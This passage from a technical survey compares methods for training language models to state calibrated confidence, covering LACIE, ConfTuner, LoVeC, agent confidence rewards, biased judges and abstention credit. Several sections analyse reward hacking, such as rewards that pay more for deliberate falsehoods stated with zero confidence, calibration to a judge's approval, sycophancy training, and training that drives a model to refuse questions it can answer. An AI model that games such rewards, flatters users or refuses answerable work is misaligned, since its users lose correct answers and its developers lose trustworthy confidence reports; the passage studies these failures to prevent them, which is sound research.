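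In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *Confidence Before Answering*, use a loss that reflects the size of each error to train confidence on a discrete scale. Their model answers and then gives its confidence as a single token from 0 to 100. The loss is the average squared error across the possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. They prove that the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the level closest to the true chance of being right, so a model that is right two-thirds of the time should say 67. If the only levels were 0% and 100%, the same loss would favor 100% for that model. A correct level therefore requires both a fine scale and a penalty that reflects the size of the error.

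### LACIE: checked answers in preference pairs

No published study appears to have trained a model with PPO-M, PPO-C or CDPO under a verifier's reward. The closest work builds preference pairs from checked answers. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used DPO to train a model so that its listeners accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. They did this in four steps:

1. A speaker model, Mistral-7B, gave ten responses to each of 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.
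2. A program checked each short answer against the accepted answers.
3. A second copy of Mistral-7B acted as the listener and estimated how likely it was to accept the response. The researchers blanked out the answer itself, so the listener had to rely on how confident the response sounded.
4. They paired responses to the same question and ranked them by correctness and acceptance.

LACIE ranks correct answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that the listener rejects equally, at the top. It ranks correct answers that the listener rejects next, and wrong answers that the listener accepts last. LACIE can change a response's hedges, tone and supporting detail, while CDPO attaches a number to a fixed response.

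The researchers compared LACIE with DPO on pairs where the preferred answer is correct and the other is wrong, which is the preference-training equivalent of a 1-or-0 reward. "Declined" is the share of responses with no extractable answer. AUROC and ECE use the listener's probability of accepting an answer as its confidence.

| Speaker | AUROC: base | AUROC: correctness pairs | AUROC: LACIE | ECE: base | ECE: correctness pairs | ECE: LACIE | Declined: base | Declined: LACIE |
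|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 13% | 35% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 13% | 33% |

Preference pairs can teach a model to sound surer when it is right, provided that something checks the answers. Correctness labels alone had a much smaller effect. The preference training also helped people reject wrong answers. In a test with 100 questions and five annotators, the annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the base Mistral-7B and 17 from the LACIE version, but almost the same number of correct answers (31 and 30). The analysis left out questions whose answers the annotators already knew.

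LACIE's ranking still has the flaw that RLCR prevents by giving a point for correctness. It ranks a wrong answer in a doubtful tone as high as a correct answer in a confident tone, and higher than a correct answer in a doubtful tone. A model free to optimize this ranking could answer everything wrongly and sound unsure. That doesn't seem to have happened, since accuracy on the questions the LACIE models answered was generally comparable to the base model's, and the base model did much worse on the questions they declined. DPO may have helped, because it learns from a fixed set of responses sampled before training, in which the wrong answers are not deliberate. An on-policy algorithm with the same ranking would be more likely to learn to make deliberate errors.

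Tan and colleagues list LACIE among the methods that do not satisfy proper scoring, and the *ConfTuner* experiments suggest that this matters for the level of confidence. Li and colleagues retrained LACIE on HotpotQA and compared it with their own method on the models' stated confidence:

| Model | HotpotQA ECE: base | HotpotQA ECE: LACIE | HotpotQA ECE: ConfTuner | Mean ECE on five datasets: LACIE | Mean ECE on five datasets: ConfTuner |
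|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

LACIE lowered the error on HotpotQA for every model, but ConfTuner lowered it further. The comparison isn't entirely fair to LACIE, which was designed to calibrate a listener's impression rather than a written percentage. ConfTuner also trains the probabilities of the confidence tokens directly, so the two methods differ in more than their scoring. Even with a proper score, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.42 after ConfTuner.

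### Preference pairs that specify a level

DPO can produce good confidence levels if the preferred copy of a response states a specific confidence. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long factual answer. For the DPO version, GPT-4o scored each sentence's factuality from 0 to 10 against reference material. The preferred copy of the answer used those scores as its confidences, and the rejected copy used random other numbers. For the GRPO version, the reward was a logarithmic score comparing the model's confidence with a factuality score. A frozen copy of the model gave the factuality score, because running GPT-4o throughout training would have cost too much.

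The table gives results for Llama3-8B on three collections of questions about people, places and other entities. The models rated fixed text in one test and text they wrote themselves in the other. ECE-M is a version of ECE for graded labels, and all figures are percentages.

| Test | Brier score: GRPO | Brier score: DPO | ECE-M: GRPO | ECE-M: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHallu, fixed text | 5.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
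| Bios, fixed text | 8.5 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| PopQA, fixed text | 11.3 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| WildHallu, own text | 6.0 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Bios, own text | 10.1 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| PopQA, own text | 10.1 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

Neither method was better overall. GRPO had the better Brier score in four of the six tests, and DPO had the better ECE-M in four. Supervised fine-tuning on the winning copies did far worse than both, with an ECE-M between 15% and 28%. DPO had the advantage of a stronger fact-checker, GPT-4o. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a copy of the model itself, DPO did slightly worse but still beat the strongest earlier method they tested.

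So preference optimization itself does not prevent good calibration, and CDPO is weak under a verifier because its labels are only "higher" or "lower". But LoVeC's solution depends on a graded score. If a verifier returns only 1 or 0, the winning number is always 10 or 0, and training never favors a number in between, such as 6. A developer could get graded targets by sampling several answers to each question and using the share that the verifier accepts. Some methods that train answers and confidence separately already do this.

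The trained models also differ in the probabilities they give to each number. In one example where 10 was the right confidence, the GRPO model ranked the numbers in order from 10 down to 0. The DPO model began with 10, 9, 8, 7 but then ranked 11, which is not on the scale, ahead of 6. This fits the way Zhang and colleagues built the preference pairs. If the correct number is 10, a losing copy with 9 counts as no less wrong than one with 0.

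### Rewards for order and rewards for level in agents

An experiment with agents, models that take a series of actions to complete a task, comes closest to testing PPO-C's incentive. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B state at every step how likely it was to complete the task. Each step's label was the outcome of the whole attempt. In one set of runs, Hathidara trained the model with GRPO on recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and varied only the reward for confidence. The middle column below follows from the paper's formulas.

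| Confidence reward | Best confidence when the chance of success is p | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical score | p | 0.88 (0.84–0.92) |
| Brier score | p | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) |
| Ranking | no fixed relation to p | 0.85 (0.79–0.89) |
| Absolute error | 0% or 100% | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) |
| Log score | p | 0.83 (0.77–0.88) |
| Decision | 0% or 100% | 0.82 (0.77–0.86) |
| None | – | 0.56 (0.48–0.64) |
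| Untrained model | – | 0.50 (0.47–0.54) |

The ranking reward is higher when the model is more confident on a successful attempt than its recent average on failed ones, or less confident on a failed attempt than its recent average on successful ones. The decision reward is nearly the same as PPO-C under a verifier, with the running mean fixed at 0.5. Its expected value is 0.5 + g(p − 0.5), where g rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the stated confidence passes 50%.

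Each of the six rewards worked much better than using none of them, and the differences among them were too small to distinguish from chance. This supports the idea that fixes carry over in one respect, which is that a model can learn to tell its successful attempts from its failed ones through a reward that only favors higher confidence on successes than on failures.

AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ordered, so the result doesn't show whether they were at the right level. Even the extreme confidences that PPO-C favors lower AUROC only slightly. Suppose that a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the model states those chances as its confidence, its AUROC is 0.83 and its ECE is 0. If it instead states 100% whenever the chance is above 50% and 0% whenever it is below, its AUROC is 0.75 and its ECE is 0.25. Most of the intervals in the WebShop experiment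 are about nine points wide, so even this eight-point drop in AUROC would be hard to detect.

Hathidara's more detailed figures show that the ranking reward left confidence in the right order but far too high. When the model stated 80% or more, its average confidence was 86%, but only 33% of those steps belonged to successful attempts, a gap of 53 points. When it stated between 20% and 80%, the average was 61%, but only 20% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, a gap of 41 points. These figures cover only the 42% of sampled responses that included a confidence in the required format. In a separate test with different data, the ranking reward reduced ECE on WebShop from 0.45 to 0.19. Because the reward doesn't specify how high confidence should be, the final level may depend on the model's starting point and on how long training lasts.

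The algorithm mattered more than the choice of reward. With a ranking reward and a small bonus for keeping confidence away from the extremes, AUROC was 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs with GRPO, and 0.80 and 0.88 with RLOO. With PPO, the algorithm behind PPO-M and PPO-C, the model didn't even learn the required format. Hathidara attributes this to starting with an untrained value model, the part of PPO that predicts future reward. A developer who uses PPO-C on a verifiable task may therefore have problems unrelated to its reward formula.

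Training on recorded attempts also can't show whether PPO-C removes the incentive to improve on hard questions, its other predicted failure, because the outcomes were fixed before training began. Hathidara also trained agents on their own live attempts in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, but with four variants of the Brier reward and no ranking or decision reward. The success rate stayed at about 20%, while ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from lower confidence overall. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts.

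## Do scoring-rule rewards work when a human or a model is the judge?

To use RLCR on requests that have no checkable answer, a developer must ask a person or a model to accept or reject each response. The reward then scores the stated confidence against the judge's approval, so the model may become calibrated to approval instead of correctness. If the judge can see the stated confidence, the scoring rule may also stop rewarding honest confidence.

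### Calibrated to approval

Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the judge approves it with probability 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.7p, and RLCR rewards the model most for stating that figure. The model would state 41% for an answer with a 30% chance of being correct and 83% for one with a 90% chance. It would be overconfident on hard questions and slightly underconfident on easy ones. A developer who knew both approval rates could recover p by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.7, but only if the rates were the same for every kind of question.

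The judge's errors also worsen the model's choice of answer. At the best stated confidence, the expected RLCR reward is the square of the probability that the judge approves the answer. If the judge approves a popular misconception 75% of the time and a correct answer 62% of the time, the misconception gets an average reward of 0.56 and the correct answer gets 0.38. The model therefore learns to give the misconception and state 75% confidence in it. A test that compared its stated confidence with the judge's verdicts would find the model perfectly calibrated.

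Some researchers deliberately train models to agree with a judge. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), a model answers a prompt and then scores its own response on five attributes, and an external judge scores the response on the same attributes. Part of the reward depends on the judge's opinion of the response and part on how closely the model's scores match the judge's. The paper notes that with a linear penalty for mismatches, a model can collect most of the reward by always predicting something near the judge's average. Good results on this objective show that a model can predict its judge's scores, which indicate whether a response is right only to the extent that the judge can tell.

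An ordinary reward model can't supply the approval probability, because a scoring rule needs a judge that gives an absolute verdict and the reward model's scores are only relative. Its training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that such scores therefore have meaning only within a prompt. PPO-C has the same problem when it uses a running mean, because it then compares scores across prompts.

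Language models can give such verdicts, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes them as badly overconfident when developers read the verdict from token probabilities. It also cites work in which reordering the options or adding a single token changed the verdict. The paper argues for a judge whose scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are correct. The judge must also stay calibrated as the trained model changes, which is harder. Training favors responses the judge overrates, so a judge that was calibrated on the starting model's responses may not be calibrated on later ones.

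### When the judge can see the confidence

The calculation in this subsection is not from a published paper. It assumes a judge that is accurate except for a liking for confident answers. If the answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the judge approves with probability p + bq, where b measures the bias. The expected RLCR reward is

2(p + bq)q − q² = 2pq − (1 − 2b)q².

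For b below 0.5, this is highest at

q = p / (1 − 2b),

or at 100% if that figure is above 1. With no bias, the best confidence is p. The table gives the best confidence for several sizes of bias.

| Chance of being correct | b = 0 | b = 0.05 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| 30% | 30% | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 67% | 75% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

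With a bias of 0.1, the judge approves one more answer in ten when the model states full confidence than when it states zero confidence. For an answer that is 60% likely to be correct, this bias raises the confidence that maximizes expected reward to 75%, and a bias of 0.2 raises it to 100%.

The model's stated confidence doesn't match the judge's approval rate in this case either. When the model states 75%, the judge approves 67.5% of its answers. The two would match if the model stated about 67%, but it earns more reward by stating a higher figure because each extra point of confidence makes approval a little more likely.

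A scoring rule still limits the damage. If the reward were only the judge's approval, any positive bias would make 100% the best confidence for every answer, including one with a 10% chance of being correct. Under RLCR, a bias of 0.1 raises the best confidence for that answer only from 10% to 13%.

No published study appears to have measured b. Leng and colleagues showed that reward models score the same response higher when it expresses more confidence, but that difference in scores is not a difference in approval probability. A developer could estimate b by showing a judge the same answers with different confidence ratings and recording how often the judge approves each version.

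The simplest remedy is to remove the confidence rating before the judge scores the answer, as PPO-C does with the reward model in preference training. This would set b to zero and make the scoring rule proper again with respect to the judge's verdict. The step is worth keeping even though PPO-C's reward formula favors extreme confidence.

Retraining the judge as in PPO-M would not work as well, because b would then be positive for good responses and negative for bad ones. If an answer has an 80% chance of being correct and b = 0.1, the confidence that earns the most reward is 100%. If the answer has a 30% chance and b = −0.1, it is 25%. Combining PPO-M with a scoring rule would therefore push confidence above the true probability for good responses and below it for bad ones.

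A judge that can't see the model's confidence rating can still be swayed by the answer's tone. If assertive wording raises an answer's approval rate from 60% to 70%, the model does best by writing assertively and giving a hidden rating of 70%, which raises its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.49. The judge's bias then favors confident prose instead of high ratings, and the rating matches the inflated approval rate. Editing the judge's activations might help because it changes how the judge responds to wording. Fein and colleagues did this to reduce the penalty on hedging, but they did not try it with a scoring rule.

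### A model as the reader instead of the judge

Reading the confidence does no harm if the reader doesn't decide whether the answer is correct. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, built a reward on this idea for Llama 2 7B, which they trained to write paragraphs that state confidence in ordinary language:

1. They turn a TriviaQA question into an open request for a paragraph on the topic, and the model writes the paragraph.
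2. A simulated reader gets the paragraph and the original question. It lists the possible answers and gives each a probability.
3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. A penalty keeps the reader's probabilities adding up to about 1, and a KL anchor keeps the model near its starting point.

The reader turns the text into a forecast, which is scored against TriviaQA's answer key. More confident wording changes the reader's forecast but not which answer is correct, so the score remains proper.

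This reward also avoids the deliberate errors that log loss can encourage. In the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested, log loss scored the model's confidence that its own answer was correct, so a wrong answer with zero confidence got no penalty. This reward applies log loss to the whole set of possible answers. A paragraph that names only a wrong answer, however doubtfully, gets a very low reward because it leaves the reader with almost no probability on the right one.

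The wording is calibrated to a particular reader, though. If the reader took "80%" to mean 70%, the model would learn to write "80%" to convey 70%. Band and colleagues therefore tested the trained model with people as well as simulated readers, and told both to ignore what they already knew about the answer.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled several paragraphs for each request and had another language model merge them into one, with the confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. They then used supervised learning to fine-tune Llama 2 on the merged paragraphs. For comparison, they used PPO to train a version on the same TriviaQA data, with a reward for correct answers and no confidence statements. The table calls this version "correctness reward".

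| Test | Accuracy: correctness reward | Accuracy: reader's log score | ECE: correctness reward | ECE: supervised phase only | ECE: reader's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated readers | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
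| Biographies, scored claim by claim | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The human result matters most, because people played no part in the training and their forecasts improved almost as much as the simulated readers' did. Calibration also improved on biographies, a task the model had not trained on.

The comparison with the correctness reward overstates the method's benefit. In every row, the ECE of the version trained with that reward is almost exactly its error rate, as it would be if readers fully believed every paragraph. Its paragraphs had no confidence statements, so readers had little reason to doubt them. The supervised phase accounts for most of the improvement, and the scoring rule then lowered ECE by a further 0.03 to 0.10. Band and colleagues also attribute some of the higher accuracy on biographies to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

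All of this still requires an answer key during training. The simulated reader makes it possible to calibrate free-form text, but it doesn't supply correctness labels for requests that have none.

### A fact-checker for long answers

LoVeC, Zhang and colleagues' method for training sentence-by-sentence confidence ratings, comes closer to using a real judge because a fact-checking model replaces the answer key. The checker's input contains the sentences but not the trained model's ratings, so b is zero by design. The remaining risk is that the model becomes calibrated to the checker's mistakes.

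To estimate that risk, the researchers had two people rate 312 sentences. The rank correlation was 0.88 between GPT-4o's ratings and the people's average, and 0.91 between the two people. GPT-4o therefore ranks sentences in nearly the same order as a person would. But a checker that rated every sentence two points too high would get the same correlation, so we can't tell from the correlation whether GPT-4o's ratings are at the right level.

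The checker's quality also affects the comparison between online reinforcement learning and preference pairs. In the main experiment, DPO's stronger checker, GPT-4o, also graded the final test. The table adds the run in which DPO used the same checker as GRPO. The results are for WildHallu, in percent, with lower values better:

| Measure | GRPO, Llama3-8B as checker | DPO, Llama3-8B as checker | DPO, GPT-4o as checker |
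|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, fixed text | 5.7 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Brier score, own text | 6.0 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| ECE-M, fixed text | 2.5 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| ECE-M, own text | 8.2 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

When GRPO and DPO used the same checker, GRPO had a better Brier score in both tests and a much better ECE-M on fixed text, while ECE-M on the models' own text was about equal. DPO's stronger checker therefore partly explains why the two methods nearly tied in the main experiment. These results come from one model and one dataset.

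Zhang and colleagues also varied the GRPO reward. On fixed text, ECE-M was 2.5% with a logarithmic score, 8.7% with squared error and 10.8% with absolute error. On the models' own text, the differences were smaller, with ECE-M at 8.2%, 9.3% and 10.4% respectively. They credit the logarithmic score's lead partly to its being a proper scoring rule, but squared error is proper too, so that can't explain the gap between those two. The logarithmic score's heavier penalty on confident errors is a more likely reason.

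The published reward code contains an incentive that the paper doesn't discuss. It raises the rescaled logarithmic score to the power 1.5 and adds a small bonus for factuality. Calculated from that code, the best rewards for three kinds of sentence are:

- 33.1 for a completely correct sentence with a confidence of 10
- 31.6 for a completely false sentence with a confidence of 0
- 27.7 for a half-correct sentence with a confidence of 5

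A model therefore earns more for an obvious falsehood with zero confidence than for a half-correct sentence with the right confidence. If a sentence can only be right or wrong, an honest attempt earns more than a deliberate falsehood only when its chance of being right is above about 95%. Damani and colleagues guard against the same reward hacking by requiring a large enough bonus for correctness.

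The trained model shows no sign of this problem. Average factuality was 0.72 before GRPO and 0.73 after, and the average answer became four words shorter. Zhang and colleagues trained for one epoch with a KL penalty and updated less than 1% of the parameters, so the model may never have sampled enough plain falsehoods to learn that they are rewarded. Longer training with this reward would be riskier.

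### A judge that rewards agreement

People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so models trained on their approval can become sycophantic and endorse users' mistaken beliefs. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether an extreme reward for agreement damages calibration. Each prompt contained a wrong answer to a TriviaQA question and asked the model to agree with it. Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO, received 1 point for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing and 0.2 for anything else. Words such as "definitely" could add up to 0.5 points, though a single one added only about 0.09.

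Sahoo then measured token confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.6% | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) |
| Trained to agree | 54.9% | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) |

The differences could easily be due to chance. A permutation test comparing the sycophantic model with the untrained one gave p = 0.38, so the experiment did not find the collapse named in the paper's title, but it doesn't rule one out. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and 750 steps may not have been enough to change this. The training also rewarded agreeable wording, while the test measured the probabilities of the letters A to D on questions where no user had expressed an opinion, so it could miss a large increase in the model's confidence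 when a user is wrong.

After the test, Sahoo recalibrated each model by fitting a correction to its output probabilities on 200 labeled questions. ECE on the remaining 800 fell to 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the fine-tuned one and 0.060 for the untrained one. The paper treats the gap between the first two as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward, but the sycophantic model ended up better calibrated than the untrained one.

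For future preference training, Sahoo proposes adding a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Like the absolute-error term in *CATTO*, this penalty is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.48 at 60% confidence and 0.40 at 100%, so training would push the model toward certainty. If the chance is below 50%, the penalty pushes confidence as low as possible, which is 25% for the favored option in a four-way choice. Squaring the difference would fix this by turning the penalty into the Brier score.

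Squaring wouldn't solve the labeling problem. Sahoo notes that the penalty needs true answers, which open-ended tasks usually lack, and suggests using agreement among the model's own samples or among several models instead. But samples and models can agree on a shared misconception. Applying a scoring rule to the sycophantic reward itself would teach the model to be confident that a user will welcome agreement, whatever the facts.

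### Judges who disagree

Even an unbiased judge gives noisy labels. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a single vote will still go to B 30% of the time. Proper scoring rules can handle this noise in principle, since a forecast of 70% still earns the best expected score, but the training algorithm may not. Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes forecasts overconfident, and they include preference modeling among the tasks with random outcomes that their results concern.

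A small example, not in their paper, shows how the division does this. Suppose the true probability is 70%, half of the sampled forecasts are 70% and half are 90%, and the reward is minus the Brier score. All the forecasts in the group are scored against the same vote.

| Vote | Reward at 70% | Reward at 90% | Advantage of 90% | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (70% of the time) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
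| B (30% of the time) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Without the division, training discourages the 90% forecast because its occasional large loss outweighs its frequent small gains. The division makes every gain and loss count as 1, so the forecast that wins more often looks better. CDPO's "high" and "low" labels have the same problem.

In their simplest experiment, Bereket and Leskovec created 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers, and used a logarithmic reward to train a minimal model to choose a forecast between 1% and 99%. With GRPO, the trained model forecast 99% for every category with a true rate above one-half and 1% for every category below. ECE was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division. All four methods guessed the more likely outcome equally often, so accuracy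 alone would not have revealed the overconfidence. The researchers calculated the same bias in the advantages for the Brier score but did not train a model with it.

The remedy is to drop the division or use another algorithm, and it applies to judges as well as verifiers. It matters most when all the responses in a group share one label, as they would if a model were forecasting which of two responses a person will prefer. In RLCR, each response has its own answer and result, so the bias may take a different form.

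For some questions, real-world outcomes can replace the judge. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast real events from information available beforehand. They scored each forecast with a proper scoring rule once the event had resolved, and the model's Brier score on forecasting benchmarks improved. These labels don't depend on a judge's taste, but each question still has only one outcome.

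Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7B model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding it according to who won each game failed, which they attribute to the noise in single outcomes and to updates that corrupted the model's written reasoning. They then changed the target to the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. They also kept the updates from affecting the reasoning, either by having the model forecast directly or by masking the reasoning tokens. With direct forecasts, the model matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than an untuned frontier model.

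The equivalent for preference labels would be to collect several votes on each response and use the share who approve as the label. If the true approval rate is 60%, the standard deviation is 0.49 for a single vote and 0.15 for the average of ten. Averaging should also make GRPO's division less harmful. If the label in the earlier example were 0.7 instead of a single vote, the 70% forecast would have a Brier score of 0 and the 90% forecast would have 0.04, so training would favor the 70% forecast with or without the division.

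Bereket and Leskovec give two reasons for learning from single outcomes anyway. Good estimates of the underlying rate may not exist in advance, and a model trained to match them has less chance to become more precise than they are. The football result fits the second concern, since Singh and colleagues report that their model's Brier score matched that of a simple table-based estimator. Bereket and Leskovec's gene-perturbation model did learn well-calibrated forecasts from one outcome per question once they removed the division. For preference data, where collecting ten votes costs ten times as much as collecting one, it is cheaper to try changing the algorithm first.

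## Does credit for abstaining survive a change of training method?

Instead of asking for a stated confidence, a developer can reward a model for saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues proposed a rule for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs λ points. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above 0 only when

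p > λ / (1 + λ).

A rational model would therefore answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds 50% for λ = 1, 82% for λ = 4.5, and 90% for λ = 9.

### Averaging over thresholds gives a scoring rule

A single penalty tests only whether the model's chance of being correct is above one threshold. Suppose a developer applies three at once, with thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% and penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3. The model gives an answer and a confidence. The reward treats it as having answered at every threshold below that confidence and abstained at the others. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the rewards are:

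| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | −0.33 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 2 | −1.33 | **0.67** |
| 80% | 3 | −4.33 | 0.07 |

Tan and colleagues extend this to a continuous range of thresholds t, each with a weight w(t). The rewards for a correct and a wrong answer at confidence c become

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

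They prove that the result is a proper scoring rule. Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. Giving every threshold the same weight produces their Brier-log hybrid. The hybrid penalizes overconfidence more heavily than RLCR because it gives more weight to thresholds above 50%, where wrong answers are penalized most.

Abstention credit and scoring rules therefore reward the same behavior. An ideal model trained with abstention credit at an 80% threshold would answer the same questions as an ideal RLCR model whose developer discards every answer below 80% confidence. In practice, the two methods can produce very different models.

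### How refusal can spread to questions the model can answer

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that training with abstention credit can lead a model to refuse almost everything. They write the model's probability of answering as σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts. The expected reward changes with v at the rate

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [(1 + λ)p − λ].

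The bracket is positive when answering is worthwhile. A KL anchor with coefficient β pulls v back toward its starting value v₀ with strength

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × β(v₀ − v).

Both expressions contain σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. The table shows the effect for λ = 4.5, β = 0.01 and a model that initially answered 88% of the time. Positive numbers indicate a push toward answering.

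| Chance of answering | Reward, question with p = 90% | Reward, question with p = 20% | KL anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.113 | −0.850 | +0.0050 |
| 10% | +0.041 | −0.306 | +0.0038 |
| 1% | +0.0045 | −0.034 | +0.0007 |
| 0.1% | +0.0004 | −0.0034 | +0.0001 |

The easier question always pushes toward answering, so a model that could adjust v separately for each question would learn roughly the right policy. Collapse requires three conditions together:

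- Answering every question loses points on average, because the mean chance of being correct is below the threshold.
- The decision to answer depends on a bounded internal signal that all questions share, so learning to refuse hard questions also makes the model refuse easy ones.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, so the reward curve appears to show steady improvement despite the problem.

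A KL penalty discourages total refusal because the starting model answers most questions, but the usual form of the penalty is finite. For a model that started by answering 88% of the time, the penalty for total refusal is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. In a calibration based on public leaderboard results, Che and colleagues found that total refusal scores better than the starting model whenever β is below about 0.12, which is above the 0.001 to 0.05 they give as the typical range in RLHF. Swapping the two distributions would make the penalty for total refusal infinite, but RLHF doesn't use that version.

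After the collapse, the model can eventually start answering again, because the push toward answering from the easier questions is weak but never quite zero. The theory predicts that this may take far longer than a normal training run.

### GRPO can replace the chosen penalty with a penalty of 1

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also cancel out the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a model refuses in seven of eight responses and answers in the other. If the answer is correct, its reward is 1 and its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong and λ = 4.5, its reward is −4.5 but its advantage is only −2.65, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty.

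When answers are this rare, GRPO encourages answering whenever the chance of being correct is above 50%. With λ = 4.5 the intended threshold is 82%, so training favors some answers that the rule was meant to discourage. When answers are more common, the division preserves the intended threshold. On questions where the chance of being correct is between 50% and 82%, the two effects balance when the model answers about once per group, so how often it abstains depends on the group size instead of the penalty.

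Che and colleagues confirmed this by calculating every possible group outcome and by training a four-parameter decision layer on top of a frozen model. Once answers were rare enough, changing λ had no effect on the direction or strength of training. When they raised the group size from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which this began fell by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4. They did not test the effect by training a full model with GRPO.

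Some versions of GRPO discard groups whose responses all earn the same reward and sample new groups. This resampling doesn't prevent the collapse, because the expected change per sampled response stays the same.

### The collapse in full models, and a repair

For their full-model experiments, Che and colleagues used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with an 82% threshold. For four-fifths of the training questions, the model had a 15% to 35% chance of being correct, and for the rest, it had at least a 90% chance. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read its probability of answering directly.

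On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

A control run supports the paper's explanation. It had no reward signal on the hard questions but was otherwise identical, and its median stayed at 1.000. After the collapse in the original run, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the gradient from the KL anchor was below 10⁻⁹. At the same step in the control run, the reward gradient had a norm of 108.

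One run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, although the model initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, when the median reached 1.0 but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many answerable questions.

To fix this, the developer makes the model answer every question and report a confidence during training, and applies the threshold for abstaining only afterward. The reward is α points for a correct answer plus 1 minus the Brier score. Every response then provides information about correctness, so the model can't lose the training signal by refusing.

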